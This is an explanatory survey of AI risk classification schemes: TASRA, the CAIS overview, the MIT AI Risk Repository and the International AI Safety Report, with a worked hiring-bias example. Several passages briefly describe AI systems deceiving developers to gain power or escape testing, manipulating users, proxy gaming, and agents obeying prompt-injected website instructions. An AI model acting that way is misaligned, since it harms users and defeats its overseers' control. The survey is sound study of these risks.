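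They kept six areas but changed some of them. The area for human-computer interaction, which had covered the dangers of conversational programs, became "human autonomy and integrity harms". Its definition includes AI systems that circumvent meaningful human control, so the scheme now covered loss of control to some extent. Their example was much milder, a program that gains a person's trust and nudges them into unsafe behaviour. They also listed the underpayment of people who label training data as a socioeconomic harm, whereas the earlier versions had covered only harms from operating a model, not from training it.

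The larger change was in how to test for a risk. Weidinger and colleagues borrowed the principle from system safety that engineers cannot establish the safety of a complex system by checking its parts one at a time. They proposed three layers of evaluation. For misinformation, testers at the capability layer measure how often a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, researchers study whether people believe those statements, which may depend on who the people are and whether the program labels its output clearly. At the systemic impact layer, researchers examine effects on society, such as a loss of trust in the news. The layers are equally important, and the boundaries between them are gradual.

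The researchers then collected the tests they knew of up to October 2023. Most measured capabilities, and three-quarters dealt with text. Only four dealt with audio, and none with video. Even the 83 tests for representation harms, such as stereotyping, covered little of the subject, because 60 dealt only with text and many of the tests for discrimination considered only gender or skin colour. A risk can therefore have a category without anyone being able to measure it.

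The 2023 paper *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* describes taxonomies like DeepMind's as invaluable for mapping harms but too broad for assessing a particular application. False information may be a high risk when a voter asks about politics and a low one when a novelist asks for a plot. The layers partly address this limitation, since testers using them consider who uses a system and in what setting.

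Shelby and colleagues, in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), sorted by harm instead of source. They reviewed computing research on harms and found the most agreement about representational harms, such as demeaning or stereotyping a group, and allocative harms, in which a group unfairly misses out on resources or opportunities. A qualified woman who is refused a job suffers an allocative harm whether the reason was old data, a careless programmer or a hostile employer. A taxonomy of harms therefore needs no rule for choosing among causes, but a regulator cannot tell from the category alone whose behaviour to change. Later work drew on such taxonomies, including *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published risks whose sources include all three DeepMind papers.

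### TASRA: who is accountable?

In *TASRA* (2023), the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a taxonomy that covered every possible case. They considered only "societal-scale" harms, which include harms to individuals if they are widespread enough. They classified these by accountability, based on whose actions led to the risk, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. Their method resembles fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers divide the ways a system can fail into branches that leave nothing out. An analyst works through five questions and stops once one settles the type.

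1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, the type is "wilful indifference".
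5. Were they mainly acting for a state? If not, the type is "criminal weaponization", and if so, it is "state weaponization".

Short stories illustrate most of the types. In a "bigger than expected" case, a social media company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter, and someone accidentally leaks the collection. In a "worse than expected" case, an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them anxious about offending people, and after some years much of the population has become distrustful. The company wanted a large effect on society but misjudged what the effect would be. "Wilful indifference" describes a company whose employees warn that its product may be harming users, while its managers keep putting off changes to a profitable strategy.

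That last type covers Krueger's selfish risk-taker, who fitted neither accident nor misuse, and is separate from the categories for innocent developers and malicious actors. To use it, an investigator must find out what the creators expected, and legal degrees of culpability pose the same difficulty.

"Diffusion of responsibility" is the counterpart of structural risk, and Critch and Russell cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe when they introduced it. Their real-world example was the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People reversed the damage. In their hypothetical example, companies compete by automating their management until a group of them can mine, build, transport and trade without human involvement. Each company's software pursues something like profit and market share. By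 the time people realise that these companies no longer serve them, everyone depends on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' activities eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch and Russell thought that most research on such large risks had concentrated on a single misaligned system. They agreed that misalignment was a problem and discussed it at length under "worse than expected", but did not give it its own type. TASRA's questions concern people, so it divides loss of control among several types according to what the AI's creators foresaw. If the creators foresaw no substantial danger, the result is "worse than expected". If they foresaw the danger and carried on, it is "wilful indifference".

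Every question in the tree has a yes or no answer, so every societal-scale harm falls into a category. The paper acknowledges that this proves little, since dividing harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive, but useless. It claims that classifying harms by accountability helps people find new risks and choose policies.

An exhaustive scheme can also be ambiguous. Under criminal weaponization, Critch and Russell discuss criminals who modify a delivery drone's software so that the drone carries explosives. But the questions in the tree are about the intentions of the technology's creators, and the people who wrote the delivery software intended no harm. An analyst who follows the questions literally might classify the attack as bigger than expected, a category that explicitly includes the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype. The attack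 fits under criminal weaponization only if the analyst treats the criminals as the creators of a new, modified system.

### Four sources of catastrophe

In the same month, the Center for AI Safety published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey for a wide audience. It divides the risks into four categories and matches each to a type of cause.

Malicious use has an intentional cause. The survey gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a religious cult that released a poisonous liquid in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. It warns that AI could give such groups much greater destructive power, and cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a program for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity. Within six hours, the program had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, some known and others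 new. Producing a list of molecules is much easier than making and spreading them, so the experiment is evidence about only one stage of an attack.

An AI race has an environmental or structural cause. Competition leads companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them, even though this is in nobody's interest. Hendrycks and colleagues include mass unemployment in this category because companies are under pressure to automate work. DeepMind's researchers had classified the same harm by its effect on workers, listing job losses among socioeconomic harms.

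Organizational risks have an accidental cause. A developer with a weak safety culture may neglect safety research, suppress employees' concerns or let a dangerous model leak. Such failures are compared to Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the space shuttle Challenger. An "accidental" cause in this sense can still involve irresponsible behavior, as it did in these examples.

The risk from rogue AIs has a cause within the system. An AI might pursue a flawed objective to an extreme degree ("proxy gaming"), or its goals might change as it adapts to new circumstances. It might also seek power, or deceive people so that it appears to be under control. Amodei and colleagues had classed the cleaning robot that disables its own vision as an accident. In the newer scheme, a dangerous version of the same fault would belong with rogue AIs. The survey splits the old category of accidents between failures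 of organisations and failures of control over the AI.

The four sources often act together. A company racing its competitors may spend less on information security, one of its models may leak, and a terrorist may then use the model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chains like this but give no rule for which event determines the category. They put the theft of a model under organizational risks and its use in an attack under malicious use, so an analyst has to choose which event to classify. They classify the deliberate release of an uncontrollable AI as malicious use, although the release creates a rogue AI.

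Their survey selects risks by severity rather than by date, and it covers both present and near-future systems. They thought smaller harms mattered too, arguing that inequality, disinformation and other present problems could grow into catastrophes and that society should work on both present harms and catastrophic risks. But their scheme includes present harms mainly as possible early stages of much larger ones.

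### A hiring system that spreads through an industry

Suppose a company sells a language model that ranks job applications, and most employers in one industry buy it. The model learned from records of earlier hires, most of whom were men, and it gives women lower scores than equally qualified men.

The bias would be a problem even if only one employer used the model. Widespread use adds a second problem, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan used a simplified model of hiring to study whether firms would be better off with a shared ranking of candidates. Each firm can rank candidates by its own private judgement or buy a more accurate ranking that all buyers share. The firms then take turns hiring their favourite remaining candidate.

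Applicants have a different concern. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) explains that if every company uses the same program and criteria, and the program always gives the same answer about a given applicant, each applicant will get an interview everywhere or nowhere.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 60% of the qualified women who apply. If they decide independently, a qualified woman who applies to all ten has about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of being rejected by all of them. If they all use the same program in the same way, that chance rises to 60%. An auditor who examined one employer at a time would see no difference, because each is equally biased in both cases. The real gap would be smaller, because human recruiters may share the same prejudices and so do not decide fully independently.

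Evidence about what happens to applicants is still scarce. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) observes that most earlier research took the employer's perspective, and warns that reliance on the same vendors may exclude some applicants from the labour market altogether. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine three objections to shared algorithms, including that people have less chance to improve their prospects through their own efforts. A shared algorithm is not necessarily bad in every respect, however, and they note that some researchers who worry about monoculture in hiring have also pointed out benefits.

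The biased scores clearly belong under discrimination in DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy, which puts software that analyses CVs and recommends historically disadvantaged groups less often in that category. The cause is the training data. Weidinger and colleagues give a real case from Amazon, where a program for ranking applicants marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Developers corrected its treatment of such terms, but the program still favoured men because Amazon's past hiring had done so. The developers did not have enough data on successful female applicants to fix this, and the company abandoned the project.

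The spread of the model is harder to classify. The automation and access area comes close because it concerns widely used applications that benefit some groups more than others, but the risks it lists are about jobs, creative work, the environment and access to the technology. The 2023 paper does mention algorithmic monocultures as something to look for at the systemic impact layer. Its example is that knowledge and creative work may become more uniform, though the same layer also covers how fairly benefits and risks are distributed. An evaluator could therefore test the scores at the capability layer, study how recruiters use them at the human interaction layer, and at the systemic impact layer count the women whom every employer rejects.

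The case fits TASRA's taxonomy only because the bias is widespread, since one employer's bias would hardly be a societal-scale harm. Critch and Russell tell a similar story, in which scientists publish an algorithm that predicts people's behaviour and employers use it to check whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some begin to steal. The police use the same algorithm and investigate the unemployed more often, and the arrests that follow make the predictions look correct.

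The paper puts this story under diffusion of responsibility. The invented hiring system may not belong there, because one company created it. If the first question in the tree is only about who created the technology, the type depends on what the company expected. The harm is bigger than expected if the company never thought its product would dominate an industry, worse than expected if it hoped to make hiring fairer everywhere, and a case of wilful indifference if it knew about the bias and kept selling. But the description of diffuse responsibility also covers cases in which nobody is uniquely accountable for the technology's use, and here dozens of employers chose to use it. Two careful readers could therefore classify the system differently. The published story has the same ambiguity, since its scientists are identifiable creators, and the paper mentions it again when introducing harms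 that are bigger than expected.

The survey by Hendrycks and colleagues does not clearly cover the hiring case, because nobody intended harm and no AI has escaped control. Proxy gaming could apply, since the model uses resemblance to past employees as a proxy for ability, but it does not pursue this aim to the extreme degree the survey describes. The AI race fits if employers bought the model because their competitors were cutting costs with it, and organizational risks fit if the vendor failed to test it. Unfair hiring in one industry is still well short of a catastrophe, and would be relevant to the survey mainly if it helped make inequality extreme or permanent.

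| Scheme | Place for the hiring system | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues (2021) | Discrimination | Unjust patterns in the training data |
| Critch and Russell | Diffusion of responsibility, or a type that depends on what the vendor expected | Lack of anyone accountable, or the vendor's poor foresight or indifference |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | None that fits well; AI race and organizational risks come closest | Competition between employers, or the vendor's failure to test |

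The choice of which cause to address has practical consequences. If better training data halve the rate of wrongful rejections in the invented example, from 60% to 30%, but all ten employers still use the same program, 30% of qualified women will be rejected everywhere. If the employers instead switch to ten independent programs, each as biased as the original, only 0.6% will be rejected everywhere, but every employer will still reject 60% of the qualified women who apply. Independence would be hard to achieve because programs from different vendors may share components, and *Picking on the Same Person* hypothesizes that the more they share, the more uniform their decisions become.

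## The MIT AI Risk Repository

By 2024 there were dozens of classifications of AI risk, and the same word could mean different things in different classifications. "Privacy" could mean that a model should not leak personal details from its training data, or it could mean freedom from government surveillance. Peter Slattery and nine colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Queensland and elsewhere, therefore collected existing classifications in a public database, the AI Risk Repository. Their paper, *The AI risk repository*, appeared in a journal in March 2026.

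The team sorted the collected risks using two taxonomies. The Causal Taxonomy records who or what causes a risk, whether the outcome was expected, and at what stage of an AI system's life the risk occurs. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks into seven areas of hazard and harm. Both classify risks as other writers described them, so the repository's statistics describe the literature on AI risk and don't directly measure the dangers of AI.

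### How the team collected the risks

On 4 April 2024 the team searched a large index of academic literature and seven preprint servers. It looked for English-language works that mentioned AI together with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". Following up citations and asking experts for suggestions brought the total to 17,288 unique records.

Two reviewers screened 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread, using a program that learned from their decisions and moved the most promising records to the top of the list. They examined 91 documents in full and kept 43. The program's ranking was not always reliable. When the reviewers had met their other conditions for stopping, one of four papers that the team already considered essential was still several thousand places down the list. They switched to a different ranking model, and the paper came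 up within the first two records.

To qualify, a document had to propose its own structured classification of AI risks across several sectors and places. The team left out works about a single industry or type of risk. It also left out works that discussed the sources of risk only in very abstract terms, a rule it added after registering its review plan. The database therefore lacks some theoretical writing about causes, even though causes are part of its subject.

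Five members of the team then copied each category and subcategory of risk into the database, with its description and page number. They kept as close as possible to the original wording to avoid adding their own interpretations.

As a result, many entries overlap. A general heading such as "privacy risks" and a more specific risk under it are separate entries, and a risk that appears in all three of DeepMind's papers can count three times. The number of distinct dangers must therefore be considerably smaller than the total number of entries, which reflects how much classifying people have done.

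The database has grown quickly since the first version of *The AI risk repository*, which covered 777 risks from 43 documents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists the later releases, and the journal paper gives the exact total for the latest.

| Release | Documents | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| December 2024 | 56 | Roughly 1,100 |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 |
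| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 |

The team has not repeated its original search. Since 2024, the repository has grown through recommendations from experts, authors already in the database and website visitors, who together suggested 122 documents, of which the team accepted 31. One of the latest additions is a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that sorts risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, so sorting by source is not limited to Western work. Recommendations are less systematic than a search, so the newer part of the collection depends more on who knows about the repository.

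### From Yampolskiy's grid to three factors

The team built both taxonomies by "best fit" synthesis. In this method, researchers try to sort a sample of their data with an existing classification, change the categories to accommodate whatever does not fit, and repeat until the categories work for all the data. This is faster than inventing a scheme from scratch, but the team acknowledged that the initial classification influences how researchers see everything they sort afterwards.

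To classify the causes of risk, the team started with Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), a paper for a 2016 workshop. The taxonomy was simple and often cited, and it defined its categories clearly enough for others to use. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted to know how an AI system becomes dangerous. His grid has two rows for when this happens and four columns for how. In the version below, the fake news example comes from the team, and the others are invented.

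| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | An army builds a system to kill | Developers train a system on incomplete data | A hardware fault corrupts a system during training | A system under development improves itself until nobody can control it |
| After deployment | Someone uses a language model to write fake news for political gain | A badly designed system misreads an instruction | A hardware fault changes a system that is already in use | A system in use rewrites its own goals |

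Yampolskiy counted the first three columns as external causes. "On purpose" means deliberate action, "by mistake" means the side effects of poor design, and "environment" covers various causes in the system's surroundings. "Independently" is the only internal cause, where the danger comes from the system itself. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) explains that the grid is meant to cover every path to a dangerous system, however unlikely the path or small the damage. Such a grid suited a team that wanted to catalogue risks without ranking them.

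The columns combine what caused the danger with whether anyone intended it. The team separated the two at first. An appendix to the April 2025 version of *The AI risk repository* describes how the scheme changed after that.

1. Three members of the team tried to classify a set of risks by cause, intent and timing. They found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be part of what caused a risk. They replaced it with "actor", which could be an AI system, a human, or something else. They had used "environment" only where there was no actor, so they moved it from the list of intentions to the list of actors.

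2. Two members classified more risks and concluded that the scheme had too many options. They reduced each factor to two main levels and a third called "Other".

3. Four experts and potential users reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" confused AI agents with AI tools, since people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. The team changed the word to "entity" and wrote fuller definitions of intent.

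In the finished Causal Taxonomy, the entity is the human or AI system whose decision or action causes the risk. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. Timing is before or after deployment. Each factor has three levels, which gives 27 possible combinations, compared with eight in the original grid.

The new scheme can also describe an AI system that causes harm intentionally. When the team first translated Yampolskiy's grid, it treated everything a system did "independently" as unintentional. Under the final definitions, the entity is AI both when a system deceives its developers to gain power and when it invents a medical fact because it has learned badly, but the first risk is intentional and the second is unintentional. This resembles the distinction between misalignment and mistakes, which was hidden by the old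 category of accidents.

The definition of "intentional" includes outcomes that are expected but not wanted. If a company sells a product knowing that it will injure some users, the injuries are intentional under a literal reading of this definition, just as they would be if a terrorist had caused them. This partly fits David Krueger's insistence that a known side effect is not an accident, but it is less helpful to an investigator who wants to distinguish people who seek harm from people who tolerate it. It is also unclear how to classify harm that someone thought was possible but unlikely.

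### Why the team added a Domain Taxonomy

The team found two kinds of classification in the literature. Some, including Critch and Russell's, described how, when or why a risk might arise. Others, including DeepMind's, listed particular hazards and harms. The team thought the second kind did not explore causes, which is too simple in DeepMind's case, since Weidinger and colleagues named a mechanism for each area. Neither kind could replace the other, because specific risks often did not fit into the causal categories, and those categories were too broad to be useful alone.

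Suppose a regulator knows only that a risk is caused by people, unintentionally, after deployment. The risk could be that a patient trusts a chatbot's medical advice too much, or that a government writes its rules too slowly. The regulator would need to know which, because they call for different expertise and remedies.

The team therefore built a Domain Taxonomy, starting with DeepMind's six risk areas from 2022. One member tested the areas on 100 risks, revised them, tested them on another 100, and then sorted the remaining 577 risks in the first release. The risks that most often failed to fit concerned faults in AI systems, attacks on those systems, and competition or weak governance. To cover them, the team added a seventh domain and several subdomains. The taxonomy now has 24 subdomains.

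| Domain | Some of its subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of sensitive information; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared view of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Mass surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
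| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Worse jobs; competitive dynamics; governance failure |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI that pursues its own goals; lack of robustness; multi-agent risks |

This scheme covers the concerns of both research communities. Biased lending belongs in the first domain, and an AI system pursuing its own goals against people's wishes in the last. The team also dropped DeepMind's labels "observed" and "anticipated", so risks don't have to be relabeled when new evidence arrives.

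However, it includes sources of harm and hazards as well as harms. Discrimination is a harm, malicious actors are a source of harm, and a system that nobody can interpret is at most a hazard. The April 2025 paper states that the database does not separate risks such as a poorly trained system from risks such as the damage it does. The same chain of events can therefore appear in several domains. For example, competition may lead a company to release a system with dangerous capabilities, which a criminal then uses for a cyberattack. Competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks are subdomains of three different domains, and the database does not record how one leads to another.

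The two taxonomies also treat mixed cases differently. If a risk fits several domains, as deliberate disinformation does, the coder (the person who assigns the categories) chooses the most relevant one. If it fits several levels of a causal factor, the coder chooses "Other", so the classification may not record the risk's specific causes.

### What the causal coding found

The April 2025 version of *The AI risk repository* gives complete results for 1,612 risks, and the journal version gives most of the newer figures for 1,725 risks. Percentages may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

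| Factor | Level | 2025 version | Journal version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 39% | 38% |
| | AI | 41% | 42% |
| | Other | 20% | 21% |
| Intent | Intentional | 34% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | 35% | 35% |
| | Other | 31% | About 30%, by subtraction |
| Timing | Before deployment | 13% | 13% |
| | After deployment | 62% | 62% |
| | Other | 25% | 25% |

These percentages exclude the roughly one in seven entries that the team could not code. In the 2025 version, the team coded 1,390 of the 1,612 risks. Most of the others lacked enough information about cause, and some were not risks by the team's definition, such as an entry that listed regulation as a topic with no explanation of what might go wrong. The newer figures are almost the same as the older ones, which is unsurprising because more than 90% of the entries are the same.

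The combinations are more informative than the separate factors. The most common combination in 2025, with 18% of entries, was risks that humans cause intentionally after deployment, which is close to what earlier writers called misuse. Risks that AI systems cause unintentionally after deployment came second, with 15%, and are close to what those writers called accidents. Misuse and accidents therefore roughly match the two largest groups, but these make up only a third of the entries.

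That seems to support Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who argued that dividing risks into accidents and misuse missed a great deal. But the remaining two-thirds include the entries with "Other" as their intent, which make up nearly a third of all entries. Often their descriptions did not make clear whether anyone expected the outcome, and clearer ones might have put many of these entries under misuse or accidents.

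The repository also counts an entry about a chatbot's rudeness as much as one about a biological weapon, so similar totals for AI systems and humans don't mean that the two are responsible for similar amounts of danger. The journal paper acknowledges that the repository does not capture likelihood or severity. It nevertheless suggests that regulators could use the Causal Taxonomy to set training requirements for the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions (a point lower than in the paper's main results) and technical standards for the 42% attributed to AI systems. This advice assumes that the entity in a risk's description is the right place to intervene, which is often not the case.

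### How wording determines the cause

Unfair discrimination shows the problem most clearly. In the 2025 version, the coders attributed 70% of the entries on this subject to AI systems, 15% to humans and 15% to "Other", even though people choose the training data, design the system and decide to use it. When the team explains the entity factor, it gives the choice of poor training data as an example of a human cause.

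The figure is so high because the coders followed the wording of each source and recorded AI as the entity when the AI system was the subject of the sentence. The April 2025 paper warns that many authors probably meant to hold developers and designers responsible for bias, but used phrases such as "the model generates…".

For example, three authors might each give a different description of the invented hiring system that ranks women below equally qualified men. A coder would probably classify their descriptions as follows.

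| Description | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives women lower scores than equally qualified men | AI | Unintentional | After deployment |
| Developers train the model on records that reflect past discrimination | Human | Unintentional | Before deployment |
| Women may lose access to jobs throughout an industry | Other | Other | After deployment |

The descriptions are consistent with one another, since each covers a different part of what happens with the same system. But a search of the database for risks caused by humans would return only the middle one.

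The percentages are therefore good evidence of how people write about AI but poor evidence of whose behaviour has to change. Writers attribute false information almost entirely to AI systems (90% of entries) and fraud mainly to people (79%). Yet the team itself advised companies that many risks "presented as being about AI" require a person to do something differently.

It is also uncertain how consistently the coders applied the categories. Three team members shared the work, but only one coded each risk, consulting the others where it seemed necessary. Two reviewers had earlier agreed on 21 of 23 articles, but they were deciding whether each article belonged in the review, which is easier than judging whether an outcome was expected.

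According to the journal paper, the team has not tested whether independent users can classify new risks reliably. It is therefore unclear whether the Causal Taxonomy avoids one of the main complaints about "near-term" and "long-term", that informed people put the same problem under different labels. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, already uses an automatic process to label incidents with the repository's categories. This shows that the taxonomy can be applied to events as well as to descriptions of risks, but not that two people would agree on the result.

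### No separate level for structure

The Causal Taxonomy has no level for structural risks. The nearest level in Yampolskiy's grid was "environment", by which he meant a mixed group of cases and not specifically social pressure. The team dropped that level when it simplified the scheme, along with the separate options "both" and "unclear" from its first adaptation of the grid.

An entry may now be classified as "Other" because humans and AI systems cause the risk together, because neither does, or because the author did not say. An analyst knows something important about the cause in the first case but nothing about it in the last.

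The journal version redefines "Other" to explicitly include risks from the interaction of humans and AI systems. It adds that existing classifications rarely developed any theory of such interactions. "Other" contains 21% of entries, but this figure does not show how many involve a real interaction and how many are just vague.

One subdomain covers the loss of human agency, which occurs when people hand important decisions to AI systems or when the systems' decisions reduce people's control. In the 2025 version, 45% of its entries have "Other" as the entity, more than in any other subdomain. This is understandable, because a gradual loss of control requires both people who delegate and systems that take over. But a reader who filtered the database for risks from AI systems would miss about three quarters of the subdomain's entries, since another 29% are under "Human".

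Many structural risks are not coded as "Other". The subdomain of competitive dynamics covers companies and states that race to develop AI and so may release unsafe systems. The coders attributed 68% of its entries to humans. That is accurate, since companies and governments consist of people, but the "Human" level also includes a lone criminal and a careless engineer. It therefore does not distinguish a person who could have prevented a harm from a group in which no individual could, the distinction that mattered to Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

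The coders attributed multi-agent risks the opposite way, putting 70% of these entries under "AI". These risks arise when AI systems interact, perhaps by colluding to raise prices, and each system may be harmless on its own. So a risk that comes from relations between parties can appear under "Human", "AI" or "Other", depending on which parties the author mentioned.

The Domain Taxonomy partly makes up for this, since someone interested in structural risks can search under competitive dynamics, governance failure and multi-agent risks. But it sorts entries by topic, so it can miss competition as a cause. If a company skips safety tests because of a rival and its product then leaks private data, the coder may well put the entry under privacy, and the rival's role will not appear in either taxonomy.

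### Life-cycle timing and time horizon

The timing factor in the repository's Causal Taxonomy refers to a stage in the life of an AI system. The near-term/long-term split, which the repository does not use as a factor, refers to the calendar or to how far AI has advanced. The two are independent, as these invented examples show.

| | Possible with present AI | Possible only with far more advanced AI |
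|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Developers train a model on biased hiring records | A system far more capable than people deceives its developers and escapes during testing |
| After deployment | A criminal uses a chatbot to write scam messages | A system that has run public services for years takes control of them away from officials |

A new forecast may change whether a risk is labeled near-term or long-term, but it does not change whether the risk arises before or after release. Life-cycle timing therefore avoids one weakness of the time-horizon labels. It is also more practical for a company, which can use it to decide whether to look for a problem during development or after release.

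Classifying risks by whether they occur before or after deployment also has difficulties. Yampolskiy did not define deployment, so the team took it to mean that end users, and not only developers, are using the product. Under this definition, if a company uses a powerful system only in its own laboratory and the system does damage there, the risk occurs before deployment. The team also concedes in the journal paper that the stages are too simple for modern AI, because developers keep monitoring, retraining and updating their models after release. If an update introduces a fault into a product that millions of people already use, the fault arises in development but after deployment.

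The team also changed what the stages describe, which is a subtler problem. Yampolskiy classifies systems by when they become dangerous, whereas the repository classifies risks by when they occur, according to the author describing them. The hiring system learns its bias in training and rejects applicants after release. It became dangerous before deployment in Yampolskiy's sense, but most authors would describe the rejections, which happen after deployment. Of the repository's entries on unfair discrimination, 61% are classified as after deployment and only 18% as before it.

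This offers another explanation for one of the repository's best-known results, that entries about risks after deployment outnumber those about risks before it by almost five to one. The journal paper suggests that too much attention to deployed systems may lead people to overlook threats from development itself. But writers may also know that a problem starts in development and describe it at the point where it hurts someone. The percentages are consistent with both explanations.

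The April 2025 paper lists near-term versus long-term among the variables that the taxonomies do not capture, along with the type of AI, the type of organisation and whether a model is open source. The team writes that these variables may matter to people who want to reduce risks, and recommends that later researchers add new dimensions. Because the repository records the cause of a risk but not its time horizon, readers have to go through the descriptions to find out which entries concern present systems and which concern speculative ones.

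### Illusory and real disagreements

The April 2025 version of *The AI risk repository* says that the repository cannot resolve disagreements about how to categorise risks or which to prioritise, but that it "may reduce illusory disagreements" and make the necessary ones easier to manage.

A disagreement is illusory if it disappears when people explain what they mean. Suppose two officials argue about whether privacy is the most urgent problem with AI. One is thinking of a chatbot that reveals medical records, and the other of a government that watches its citizens. The Domain Taxonomy puts leaks of sensitive information under privacy and security, and mass surveillance under malicious actors. Once the officials see that these are separate entries, they may find that they agree about both.

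Suppose instead that both officials mean medical records, but one would rather spend the money on preventing a loss of control. The repository lists the two risks under different causes and domains, but it has no information about how likely either one is or how many people it would harm. The team left the rating of severity and likelihood to later research, such as the 2026 survey of 272 experts. The officials would still have to settle for themselves the moral question of how to weigh patients alive today against people who may live in the future.

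## The International AI Safety Report's three categories

Slattery's team at MIT catalogued risks as other writers had described them but did not judge how serious they were. Governments wanted an assessment of the evidence, and the experts who produced one also sorted risks by source. In November 2023, the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The UK, which hosted the summit, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver the report, with a secretariat at the UK AI Safety Institute (UK government, 2025).

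The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of tasks, such as a large language model. Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim version of May 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), and 96 to the first full edition of January 2025, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). More than 100 contributed to the edition of February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide the content and do not recommend policies. The United States had a member on the panel in 2025 but is not listed for 2026.

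The team issued two shorter updates between the full editions. The First Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and a Second Key Update covered technical safeguards and risk management. The February 2026 edition seems to be the latest, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published that November, still cites it.

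### Three mechanisms of harm

All three versions use the same categories. Bengio and colleagues describe them in 2026 as a way to analyse different mechanisms of harm:

- Malicious use means that people deliberately use AI systems to cause harm. A scammer, for example, may clone a relative's voice and ask for money.
- Malfunctions occur when AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, as when a chatbot gives a patient bad advice that nobody intended.
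- Systemic risks arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. If thousands of companies automate the work of beginners, for instance, young people may struggle to start a career even though every system works as intended.

These definitions don't refer to time. Bengio stated in 2025 that each category contains risks that have already materialised and others that might in the next few years. Malicious use, for example, includes fake sexual images. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had generated such images of them without their consent. Malicious use also includes help with biological weapons, for which the evidence is much less direct. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

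The first two categories resemble the older division into misuse and accidents. The third covers the effects of widespread use, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risk concerns the incentives and competition behind a harm. A race between developers therefore has no heading of its own among the risks. In the interim version, Bengio listed "cross-cutting risk factors", both technical and societal, alongside the three categories. The full editions drop that heading but discuss technical, societal and institutional challenges in their chapters on risk management. The 2026 edition also mentions competition under loss of control, because companies under pressure may skimp on safeguards that take time or money. The report thus treats competition as an influence on many risks, much as Clarke and Whittlestone had recommended for structure in general.

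The International AI Safety Report says its categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive", but it gives no rule for classifying risks that fit more than one. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions on a website, and an AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf) reads and obeys them. The attack involves both malicious use and a malfunction. The report describes these attacks in the section on reliability, under malfunctions, and refers readers to the section on cyberattacks, under malicious use, for more. It also warns that a risk's inclusion does not imply that it is likely, severe or in need of a policy response.

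### From thirteen headings to eight

The interim report had the same thirteen subjects as the edition of January 2025, under slightly different names. The change came in 2026.

| Category | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
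| | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| | Bias | No heading |
| | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| | Global AI R&D divide | No heading |
| | Market concentration and single points of failure | No heading |
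| | Risks to the environment | No heading |
| | Risks to privacy | No heading |
| | Risks of copyright infringement | No heading |
| | No heading | Risks to human autonomy |

The 2026 report dropped the separate headings that the 2025 report gave to bias, privacy, the environment, copyright, market concentration and the global divide in research and development (R&D), which is the gap between the few countries that develop general-purpose AI and the rest. The malicious use category kept all four of its subjects, while systemic risks lost five of its six and gained one.

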